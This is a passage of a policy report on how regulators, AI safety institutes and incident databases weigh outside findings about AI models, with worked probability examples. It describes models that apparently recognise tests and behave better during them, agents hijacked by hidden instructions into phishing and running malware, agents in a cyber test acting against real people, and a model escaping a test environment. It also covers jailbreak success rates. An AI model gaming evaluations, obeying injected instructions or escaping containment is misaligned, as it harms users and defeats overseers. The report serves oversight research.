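CAISI's job is more commercial and political than AISI's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan also directs it to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The centre was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation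 and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the evaluations discussed here carry the old name.

Neither institute appears to have a dedicated public channel for unsolicited findings. The university team could write to either of them but would have no right to a reply. Published tools may be more likely to attract an institute's interest. For example, CAISI used AgentDojo to study attacks that hijack AI agents. AgentDojo is a free set of simulated workplaces, banks and other settings that researchers at ETH Zurich built.

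### Cisco's 50 prompts and the government's evaluation

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well as leading American ones. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania soon tested its safeguards. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. Eight months later CAISI published its own evaluation.

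| | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Published | January 2025 | September 2025 |
| DeepSeek models | R1 | R1, R1-0528 (an update) and V3.1 |
| Comparison models | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Claude Opus 4 |
| Jailbreak method | Automated search for each request | A common jailbreaking technique |
| DeepSeek's result | 100 per cent | 94 per cent for R1-0528, its most secure model |
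| Comparison results | From 26 per cent (o1) to 96 per cent (Llama) | 8 per cent for the US models |

Cisco wrote that R1 had "failed to block a single harmful prompt". More exactly, the program found at least one working jailbreak for each of the 50 requests, and Cisco did not report how many attempts this took. The test cost less than $50, so other laboratories could have afforded to repeat it, but one reader had to ask in the comments for a detailed procedure.

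Fifty requests are enough to show that R1 was much weaker than some of its rivals. All 50 attacks on R1 succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent Wilson interval of 93 to 100 per cent for its attack success rate. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports a rate of 26 per cent for o1, for which the interval is 16 to 40 per cent. But Futurism's *DeepSeek Failed Every Security Test* reports 96 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1, for which the interval is 87 to 99 per cent, so the difference between R1 and Llama could easily be chance.

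Llama's result also weakens Cisco's suggestion that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have compromised R1's safety. Cisco did not test this, and Llama, which comes from one of the world's richest companies, did almost as badly as R1. DeepSeek may simply have put little effort into safeguards, as another reader suggested. Cisco sells AI security products and ended its summary by recommending that businesses use third-party safeguards.

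CAISI used a different attack from Cisco's and reported its main result for a later version of R1, so it did not strictly reproduce Cisco's test, and its 94 per cent can't confirm Cisco's 100 per cent. But the result makes it much less likely that R1's apparent weakness came from a quirk of Cisco's method, which is more useful to a regulator than a second laboratory running the same program.

CAISI also extended the finding from chat to agents. It hid malicious instructions in the material that agents were working on. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on the American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

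### Whether the American tests are fair to foreign rivals

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the evaluation as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, saying that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that it was not asserting any model's superiority, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

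Hartford, who makes open AI models, accuses NIST in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* of turning open science into a security scare. Hartford points out that CAISI reported no malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the evaluation proved spying, but a model with no backdoor can still be very easy to jailbreak.

The choice of comparison models matters more. The American models CAISI tested did not include Llama, which had done nearly as badly as R1 in Cisco's test. Leaving it out was reasonable, since Llama 3.1 was more than a year old by then, but the results are weaker evidence about American models in general than about the four tested. Test conditions can also differ between models. In the 2026 tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards, CAISI ran the Chinese model on its own servers but reached the American ones through their makers' online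 services, with any extra filters switched on. CAISI warns that testing GLM-5.2 through an online service might have given different results. However, attackers can also run an open-weight model on their own servers, so its safeguards have to work there.

Within those limits, CAISI seems to measure fairly. It reported that none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. Any bias is more likely to be in what it chooses to test and publish. Since the first DeepSeek evaluation, it has published reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, all Chinese, and has used American models mainly for comparison. In July 2026 a private organisation, FAR.AI, showed how easily people could jailbreak the American models Grok and Gemini.

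FAR.AI also tested the safeguards of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI's evaluation of the model's ability and cost did not cover. *Security Stress Test* reports that three fairly simple kinds of attack succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time through DeepSeek's official online service, and that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

### Getting the same result in different laboratories

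Both institutes belong to the international network whose evaluation guide was mentioned earlier. In the network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers ran the same kinds of test on Llama 3.1 405B, covering academic knowledge, several languages and the model's tendency to invent facts. A 2025 exercise tested agents, and its organisers focused on problems of method rather than scores. The exercises are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to run the same test in several places than of how safe any model is.

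CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of 489 software problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. CAISI thinks this is probably because evaluators differ in the instructions they give the models, the software they run them with and how much text they let them produce. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, the model scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt supplied by its developer. Software can check the answers to all these tests, so jailbreak tests probably leave even more room for disagreement.

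An institute can check its setup by first reproducing a result that everyone accepts. Before relying on its own scores for GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced the developer's published results on two benchmarks, which suggested that it had set the model up correctly. An institute re-testing the university team's chatbot could first send it some of the harmless questions from the team's logs. If the answers were very different from those in the logs, the institute would have reason to suspect that it was testing a different version.

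### Models that recognise a test

A laboratory can set up a test correctly and still get a misleading result if the model behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. AISI tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with alignment evaluations, which check whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. The model considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

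A clean result is much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests and behaves better during them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks. If it can't recognise tests, the chance that it behaves well in 100 independent test runs is about 1 in 38,000, so a clean result would be very reassuring. Now suppose it recognises the test in 96 per cent of runs and always behaves well when it does. It will then misbehave in only 0.4 per cent of runs, and the chance of 100 clean runs rises to about 67 per cent. This is the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may not change its behaviour at all.

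When a model may have detected that it was being tested, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass, because good behavior put on for the test can't explain a failure. The developer could argue that the model treated the test as a game and would have been more careful in real use. An institute can check that by repeating the test in a more realistic setting.

Because the university team found a failure, the possibility that the model recognized the test does little to weaken the finding. If an institute repeated the test and found no failure, that result would be more doubtful, since the model may have recognized the test and behaved better than usual. To reduce this problem, the institute could replay the team's conversations through ordinary user accounts at a normal pace.

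Testers rely partly on a model's written reasoning to notice when it suspects a test, and this may become harder to do. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

More realistic tests can also be dangerous. In one of AISI's cyber evaluations, agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and some took sustained action against real people. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that AISI resumed most of its work about the end of September, after restricting internet access and adding live monitoring. Such restrictions are sensible, but they could make it easier for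 a model to recognise a test.

### What institutes publish, and what they may keep back

An institute can download an open-weight model without asking anyone. It needs the developer's help to test a closed model in ways ordinary customers can't, and usually to test one before release. In the United States, a presidential order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the arrangement is voluntary. An institute that embarrasses a developer may therefore find it harder to get access to the next model.

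Dependence on access can affect what an institute publishes even if nobody makes a threat. Its staff may soften a report, leave out the company's name, or share the findings privately and hope for a fix. If an institute found serious weaknesses in four of the ten models it tested, but published only the reports that developers were happy with, a regulator would see six good results and no bad ones. Dependence on access could also help explain why CAISI's critical reports are about Chinese open-weight models, though CAISI's instructions from the White House are a simpler explanation.

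The findings in AISI's public summaries can be informative but of little use in a particular case. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, which is progress. The report also says that protection "still varies across companies", but a regulator with a report about one chatbot needs to know which companies have weaker protection. AISI may have good security reasons for not naming them in public, but it could still tell a regulator in confidence.

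Governments can also stop their own institutes from publishing. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing, after reports that it had been ordered to stop. Budd (2026) also described an executive order that sets up classified tests of models' cyber abilities and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated July, so the halt was not immediate. ABC News reported that by November the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head, and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the government could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

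If the university team sent its report to an institute and heard nothing, the institute might have failed to repeat the attack, never tried, or confirmed it and told only the developer. A regulator should ask which of these happened, what access the institute had, and whether the developer could change or block the institute's report. The European Commission depends less than an institute does on developers' goodwill, since it can order a developer to give its evaluators access to a model.

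## How incident databases treat findings that have caused no harm

An AI safety institute that confirms the university team's finding may tell only the developer. If the finding goes into a public database, regulators and other developers can still look it up years later. Whether it is included depends mostly on how the database's operators define an entry. Some databases require evidence of harm, and others require a plausible danger. The system for ordinary software flaws requires neither, but it leaves out most jailbreaks.

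### Databases of events

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of cases in which AI has allegedly done harm. In 2024 it held more than 750 incidents, backed by over 3,000 published reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Its editors accept only events that someone has documented publicly, so the team would have to publish its summary first.

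*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. Near harm means the system helped start a chain of events that could readily have caused harm, but something outside the system stopped it. For example, it is near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down.

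The university team's test started no such chain of events, because nobody tried to use the answers. Editors normally file such a demonstration as an "issue", their term for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The AI Incident Database gives the example of an altered stop sign that fools image-recognition software. It doesn't count this as an incident because nobody has exploited the weakness.

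The ricin case in Gujarat might qualify as near harm, since the police intervened from outside. But editors also ask whether the event would probably have happened in much the same way without AI. OpenAI's reply that the information was already available online would be relevant to that question, as it is to marginal risk.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which AI leads to harm, and a hazard as one in which it "could plausibly lead" to harm. The 12 answers should count as a hazard if they are accurate. However, the monitor takes its entries only from news articles, and a system for open submissions is still in development. Mindgard's finding about Kimi had a good chance of being included because the BBC reported it, but the monitor would have missed an equally serious finding that no journalist covered.

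The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify events in the news. The models label each event, then each article about it, and the most common label among the articles becomes the event's final label. The way journalists write about an event can therefore determine whether it is listed as an incident or a hazard. That may be why the monitor lists Kimi K3's escape from a test environment as an incident, although "hazard" seems to fit better. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

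MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, runs a more private scheme called AI Incident Sharing. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident, and a group of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. The scheme covers real-world incidents in systems in use. A controlled test of a public chatbot probably falls outside it, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous. MITRE (2025) planned separate reports of verifiable, reproducible vulnerabilities, which would suit the team better.

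### Databases of flaws

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) collects failures of general-purpose AI whether or not they have hurt anyone. AVID sorts its reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

- an issue, based on one example or a handful
- an advisory, based on several incidents but still qualitative
- a measurement, with data and a metric
- a detection, which is a measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical

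AVID would classify the team's 12 successes in 400 attempts as a measurement. It uses "issue" for a failure backed by little evidence, whereas the AI Incident Database uses the word for a harm that hasn't happened. AVID also has a category for recurring failures, called vulnerabilities. Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID* that it will add no more of them for now because the field has not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

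The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly disclosed software flaw a unique number. A flaw can get a number before anyone has exploited it. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) cover weaknesses that an attacker could use to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data. They also cover conditions that allow someone to violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". An outside testing team could argue that a ban on help with biological weapons is such a policy.

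Another rule makes that argument difficult. Under that rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" defence should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the defence is fundamentally ineffective or has a specific fault in its implementation. A safeguard that stopped 388 of 400 attempts is not fundamentally ineffective. The team would have a stronger case if it presented the one approach that worked 60 per cent of the time as a specific fault.

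The CVE rules forbid rejecting a flaw solely because it involves AI, but they normally let the product's supplier decide first whether it gets a CVE number. OpenAI (2025), which assigns CVE numbers for its own products, excludes jailbreaks and asks people to report them through other channels. NVIDIA argues that a model's statistical behaviour, such as its susceptibility to adversarial inputs, isn't a vulnerability by CVE's definition, and that the numbers should generally go to flaws in applications and frameworks. NVIDIA has an interest in the answer because it makes AI models, but *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* records a similar view from the CVE Program's AI working group, that most issues arise in applications of models.

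On this view, attacks that hijack an AI application and run malicious code can get CVE numbers, and some have, but an attack that extracts a working protocol for a biological weapon probably can't, even though it could do far more harm. That is reasonable for a system that security staff use to decide what to patch, but it means a regulator can't treat a missing CVE number as a sign that a finding is minor.

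A supplier's refusal isn't necessarily final. If the flaw is already public, and the supplier declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If an organisation that assigns CVE numbers can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number. The team could therefore get a ruling from someone other than the developer, but the ruling would probably go against the team.

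| Database | Who submits, and who checks | What happens to the 12 answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submitters send published sources; editors review them | Accepted as an issue, not an incident |
| OECD monitor | Nobody submits; language models sort the news | A hazard if the press covers it, otherwise absent |
| AVID | Anyone; AVID's team reviews reports sent by form | Accepted as a measurement |
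| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone; trusted contributors see the anonymised result | Probably out of scope |
| CVE | The finder asks the supplier first, and can then go higher | Probably refused |

### Disputed and fixed entries

After an entry appears in the AI Incident Database, the developer may deny the finding or fix the flaw. Editors can attach the developer's reply as a further source, but they do not decide who is right. They record concrete actions, such as a patch or an investigation, as responses. If later reporting undermines the main claim, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to pause or revise the entry, and the editors may have to reclassify or remove it.

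The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later ones are likely to become a separate event. If, a month later, a government laboratory failed to replicate the team's test, the news might appear as a new entry while the original stayed unchanged.

Anyone who disagrees with a CVE record can dispute it. If the record is then tagged "disputed", it must include an explanation, and program members must show the tag and the explanation wherever they display the record. The record stays public. A separate status, "rejected", is for records that turn out to be duplicates or to describe no vulnerability. A disputed tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, from the CVE Program's podcast We Speak CVE.

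Most disputed records are never withdrawn. *All American CVE Rejects*, a blog post by the security company runZero, found that only 18 of the disputed records for 2025 were later rejected, while about 85 per cent remained published and tagged as disputed. A record can stay disputed simply because nobody has settled the argument, so its continued publication doesn't show that the finder was right.

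CVE records should list the versions in which the supplier has fixed the flaw. An older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* says that a patch does not prove there was a vulnerability. This rule would be useful for AI too, because developers would be slower to patch if regulators treated every patch as an admission that the model was vulnerable.

AI databases could copy the disputed tag with two changes. First, the explanation should state whether the developer denies that the attack works, or accepts that it works but denies that the answers are harmful, because a regulator would need a laboratory to settle the first dispute and biologists to settle the second. Second, a "fixed" label should include a date and the name of whoever confirmed the fix, because chatbot users often can't see which version they have and the label may otherwise record only the developer's claim.

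### Why the number of entries misleads

AVID's 2026 list includes 51 consecutive entries about one model, Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, all dated 20 February. Each covers one test from the same automated scanner. Elsewhere in the list, a jailbreak that works on several models has a single entry. Ranking models by number of entries would put this Kimi model near the top for danger, mainly because someone ran a scanner on it and filed each test separately.

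Combining databases creates more duplicates. The first 58 entries in the same AVID list already have CVE numbers, so a combined total would count those flaws twice. Participants at a forum in July 2026 also described a rise in repeated findings, false positives and hallucinated flaws from AI tools, according to notes from the CVE Program (2026). One speaker, Jerry Gamblin, argued that CVE is a naming system and that growth in its catalogue should not be mistaken for growing danger.

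Press coverage distorts the totals further. Atherton and McGregor expect the AI Incident Database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting. They warn researchers not to use its counts to compare the safety of AI systems without a sound measure of how much people used or tested each one.

The effect of testing alone can reverse a comparison. Suppose developer A invites outsiders to attack its model, and they make 10,000 attempts. Developer B bans the testers it catches, so they manage only 1,000. Attacks succeed 1 per cent of the time on A's model and 4 per cent of the time on B's. If every success becomes an entry, the expected totals are

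A: 10,000 × 0.01 = 100

B: 1,000 × 0.04 = 40

A's model is safer than B's but has two and a half times as many entries. If B's testers also withheld half their successes for fear of losing their accounts, B would have only 20 entries and A would look five times as bad. A regulator that relied on these totals would punish A for its openness.

Merging duplicates helps if both models have had plenty of testing. Suppose the successes come from 5 distinct flaws in A's model and 20 in B's, and each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of exposing any particular flaw. The chance that n attempts expose a given flaw at least once is 1 − 0.998^n. Testers would almost certainly find all 5 of A's flaws in 10,000 attempts and about 17 of B's 20 in 1,000, so the merged totals would correctly show more flaws in B's model. With only 1,000 attempts on A's model and 100 on B's, they would find an average of 4.3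 flaws in A's and 3.6 in B's, and A's model would look worse again.

A better remedy is to publish the number of attempts beside each success. The flaw report form described earlier allows this but does not require it. Even then, success rates would be comparable only if the testers had used similar attacks and grading.

Some uses of an incident database don't require knowing how often a harm occurs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses of incident data, including preventing repeats, spotting new risks and estimating risks for insurance. One well-documented entry may be enough to spot a new risk, but an insurer needs to know the rate of harm.

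Recent research has looked more at how the databases differ than at how much they miss. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, report that the 12 systems in the FLARE-AI survey varied widely in scope, categories and disclosure policies. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify CVE entries from 2021 to 2025 as unrelated to AI, about the AI supply chain or about adversarial attacks. Without this sorting, a count of "AI vulnerabilities" can mix attacks on models with ordinary memory bugs in the software that runs them.

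### Serious incidents and near misses in EU law

The AI Act's "serious incident" is narrower than any of the databases' main categories, because it requires that one of the harms listed in the Act has occurred. The Code of Practice also takes account of near misses. The table compares three events under the different definitions.

| Event | AI Act and Code | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
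| The team obtains 12 harmful answers in a test | Not a serious incident, and doubtful as a near miss | Issue | Hazard |
| Police stop someone who was using such answers to prepare an attack | Near miss | Incident | Hazard |
| Someone dies in an attack that relied on such answers | Serious incident | Incident | Incident |

The developer must report only the third event to the AI Office as a serious incident, although the other two may require it to update its Model Report. California's list of critical safety incidents is even narrower.

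The Code also gives a reason to record findings that have caused no harm. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that information about the causes of a serious incident is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten before they learn of it. They therefore accept that they need to document relevant information beforehand. If someone later used the team's approach in an attack, a dated database entry would help establish when the developer could have known about it.

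Regulators have so far made little formal use of these databases. The Code comes closest, since it names incident databases among the sources developers should review. In the United States, McGregor presented the AI Incident Database's work at a NIST workshop on incident management in May (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The OECD plans to add court rulings and supervisory decisions to its monitor, which would give regulators some entries that an official body had already examined.

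A developer that follows the Code could still miss the university team's finding if its staff searched the AI Incident Database only for incidents, because the editors would have filed the finding as an issue. The AI Office could prevent this by telling signatories to search for issues and hazards as well.

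## How much weight a finding can bear at each stage of a decision

A regulator that receives the university team's report can take five steps of increasing severity: opening a file, demanding information, ordering a re-test, imposing urgent limits on the model, and punishing the developer. As a lead, the report is enough to justify opening a file, but it is seldom enough to justify punishment. Whether it justifies the steps in between depends on how much it should change the regulator's view of the model.

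### How a finding changes a regulator's belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of that change. Let R mean that the model is unacceptably risky, and let E be the new evidence. The regulator's belief in R after seeing E should be

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / [P(E | R) × P(R) + P(E | not R) × P(not R)]

where P(R) is its belief beforehand, and P(E | R) and P(E | not R) are the chances of seeing such evidence for a risky and an acceptable model.

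As an invented example, suppose the regulator starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model is risky, and outsiders can jailbreak 90 per cent of risky models and 60 per cent of acceptable ones. A jailbreak that no outside expert has assessed and nobody has repeated raises the probability only to 0.09/0.63, or about 14 per cent. Now suppose that experts confirm the answers are dangerous and a second laboratory reproduces them. If such findings exist for 50 per cent of risky models and 5 per cent of acceptable ones, the probability rises from 10 per cent to 0.05/0.095, or about 53 per cent.

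The table applies the same numbers to 1,000 models, assuming that somebody checks every jailbreak.

| Evidence about the model | Risky models (of 100) | Acceptable models (of 900) | Share that are risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare jailbreak, before checking | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Experts verify it and a laboratory reproduces it | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| It fails the check | 40 | 495 | 7% |

Checking a finding is valuable because the result can greatly raise or lower the regulator's belief that the model is risky. A jailbreak that fails the check leaves the regulator slightly less worried than before it heard of the model. But half of the risky models never produce a verified finding, so the lack of one doesn't show that a model is safe.

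The results depend heavily on the inputs. The verified finding raises a starting belief of 2 per cent to only 17 per cent, but raises one of 30 per cent to 81 per cent. The assumption that outsiders can jailbreak 60 per cent of acceptable models may also be out of date, given how well two of the models in FAR.AI's tests held up. If the share were only 10 per cent, a bare jailbreak would raise the belief from 10 to 50 per cent.

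Repeated reports are easy to overcount. Ten independent jailbreaks would raise the belief to about 87 per cent, but ten people who copy an attack from the same website provide little more evidence than one person would.

### What each step requires

A step is worth taking if its expected gain exceeds its expected cost. If it gains B when the model is risky and costs C when the model is acceptable, a regulator with belief p should take it when pB > (1 − p)C, which means

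p > C / (B + C)

The figures in the next table are also invented.

| Step | B | C | Break-even belief | Outside evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a file | €1 million | €1,000 | 0.1% | A plausible, specific report |
| Demand information | €5 million | €100,000 | 2% | The same |
| Order a re-test | €8 million | €1 million | 11% | A bare jailbreak, with enough detail to repeat it |
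| Impose urgent limits | €50 million | €50 million | 50% | A verified and reproduced finding |
| Punish | – | – | – | Rarely any, without evidence of what the developer did |

With these figures, the regulator should request basic information about every model, because its starting belief of 10 per cent is well above the 2 per cent threshold for doing so. A bare jailbreak is just enough to justify a re-test, and a verified finding is just enough to justify urgent limits. The formula doesn't apply to punishment, which depends on whether the developer broke a rule.

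For biological weapons, B could be much larger. If urgent limits would gain €500 million, the break-even belief falls to 9 per cent, and the regulator should restrict every model before reading any report. A regulator that believes this needs rules for the whole market, because an emergency order against one developer would leave the other developers' models unrestricted. It should also publish its thresholds in advance. Doing so would make it harder to move a threshold for a favoured company, and people who disagree about how dangerous models are may still agree on what to do if certain evidence appears.

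Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, make a related argument about legislation. They distinguish rules about what developers may do with their systems from rules about how developers work, such as duties to register models, assess risks and keep records. They argue that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone the first kind of rule but is a reason to adopt the second, because it produces better evidence. By the same reasoning, a weak finding about a single model is a good reason to ask for more information about it, even though it is a poor reason to restrict it.

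Asking may achieve little if the developer has kept no records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, so the duty to keep records has to exist before the finding arrives. The regulator can at least preserve existing evidence. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that on 8 January 2026, when users of the social network X were making sexualised images with the chatbot Grok, the European Commission extended an order to preserve X's internal documents and data about Grok. In the invented case, a similar order could preserve the March version of the chatbot and the team's conversations, so that a quick patch would not destroy the evidence, and it would place little burden on the developer.

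### The Volkswagen road tests

In the Volkswagen emissions case, outsiders found an anomaly and officials then spent 16 months establishing its cause. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on American roads. The group expected the cars to do well and hoped to use them as an example for Europe.

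The engineers published their results in May 2014. A BMW mostly stayed within the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, but a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Yet both Volkswagens had met the limit on a rolling road in a California state laboratory.

The BMW made the results much more informative because it showed that a diesel car could stay near the limit in ordinary driving. But a test of two Volkswagens couldn't show how many others had the problem, and the engineers did not accuse the company of cheating. Volkswagen told regulators that the causes were technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a fix in December 2014.

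According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, California's regulator then re-tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the recall had helped only a little. It widened its tests and found that none of Volkswagen's explanations fitted the results. The two agencies said they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models without a proper explanation. Volkswagen admitted only then that its software recognised an official test and reduced emissions during it. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

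The road tests justified questions and a re-test, but on their own they would not have supported the penalty. The agencies could also threaten to withhold approval for new cars, whereas developers of general-purpose models don't need the AI Office's approval before they start selling. If the agencies had only repeated the standard laboratory test, they would have dismissed a true finding, and an AI regulator could make the same mistake with a model that detects when it is being tested.

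### The counts of Grok's images

In January 2026, users replied to photographs on X with requests such as putting a woman in a bikini, and Grok posted the resulting sexualised images in public. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, stresses that users "did not need to circumvent the system". Outsiders were counting images that already existed, so nobody could object that the results came from an artificial test.

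Bouchaud (2026) published the AI Forensics count in *Grok Unleashed* on 5 January. The New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, each published a larger estimate later that month. The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days* describes how both estimates were made.

| Who counted | Images examined | What they counted | Share |
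|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| New York Times | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |

TechSpot reported a still higher figure, 85 per cent, from another researcher, Genevieve Oh. The counts differ partly because they cover different dates and use different definitions. Those in the table also relied on AI models to sort the images, and people checked a selection in at least two cases. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand, which can confirm a share of 53 per cent only to within about 10 percentage points. But even the lowest count implied a very large problem, and The New York Times (2026) put its own minimum at 1.8 million images. A regulator deciding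 whether to open a file therefore did not need to know which count was best.

The number of images of children is much less certain. The campaign group found 101 sexualised images of people who were probably children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95 per cent interval of about 19,000 to 28,000. Classification errors could matter more, because a program that wrongly flagged one image in 200 would flag about 100 in a sample of 20,000 that contained no images of children. A person therefore needs to look at every flagged image. Bouchaud manually searched a different sample and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing.

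By December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) was citing the estimate as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse. That wording turns an extrapolation into a minimum and a description into a legal category, although Bouchaud had said explicitly that the AI Forensics report offered no legal assessment. Even a few such images would be extremely serious, but a regulator should check the original count before relying on a number.

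### What officials still had to establish about Grok

*Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) reports that Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, before the two larger estimates came out. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) attributes the decision to "widespread reports" and does not cite a count. PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* links the decision to statements by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that combats child abuse images. The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January. Its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says that the risks "seem to have materialised" and also gives no number.

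The counts may have added to the pressure on both regulators, but the images were probably enough for them to open a case. Malaysia and Indonesia went much further on similar evidence, blocking Grok on the day Ofcom opened its investigation. Ofcom would have needed a court order to block X, and it said in February that the law sets "a high bar" for one (Ofcom, 2026).

To punish X, the regulators have to show what the company did. Ofcom is examining whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate steps to prevent it and removed it quickly. It sent X legally binding requests for information the week after it opened the case. If it finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that X broke its duties, it must issue a provisional notice and let X reply before deciding on a fine of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom did not announce a provisional notice in its October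 update.

In its own investigation, Ofcom also found a problem that was not in the reports about Grok. In certain circumstances, users who had not proved their age could see pornography that X was supposed to hide from them. X fixed this after Ofcom raised it.

The Commission has to establish whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform. Vergnolle examined X's three annual risk reports and found that none of them assessed Grok. For this question, her finding is more useful than any count of images. Like the evidence in the Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI, it came from the company's own documents.

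The Commission had not decided the case by early December, and its investigation of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram suggests that a decision can take years. The preliminary findings in that investigation, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), came more than two and a half years after proceedings opened, and Meta can still inspect the file and reply.

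Meanwhile, outsiders could check whether X had fixed the problem. AI Forensics found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10 per cent by 13–14 January. X announced new safeguards on 15 January, which Ofcom (2026) welcomed while keeping its investigation open. AI Forensics found that Grok could still produce sexualised images on 20 January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Grok went on producing such images even when users said that the people shown had not consented.

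However, good evidence can't make up for a gap in the law. Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images made by the separate Grok app, because Britain's Online Safety Act did not cover them.

The Volkswagen and Grok cases were easier for regulators than the university team's would be, because the cars were polluting the air and the images were hurting real people. Nobody is known to have used the 12 answers.

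### Four policies for outside findings

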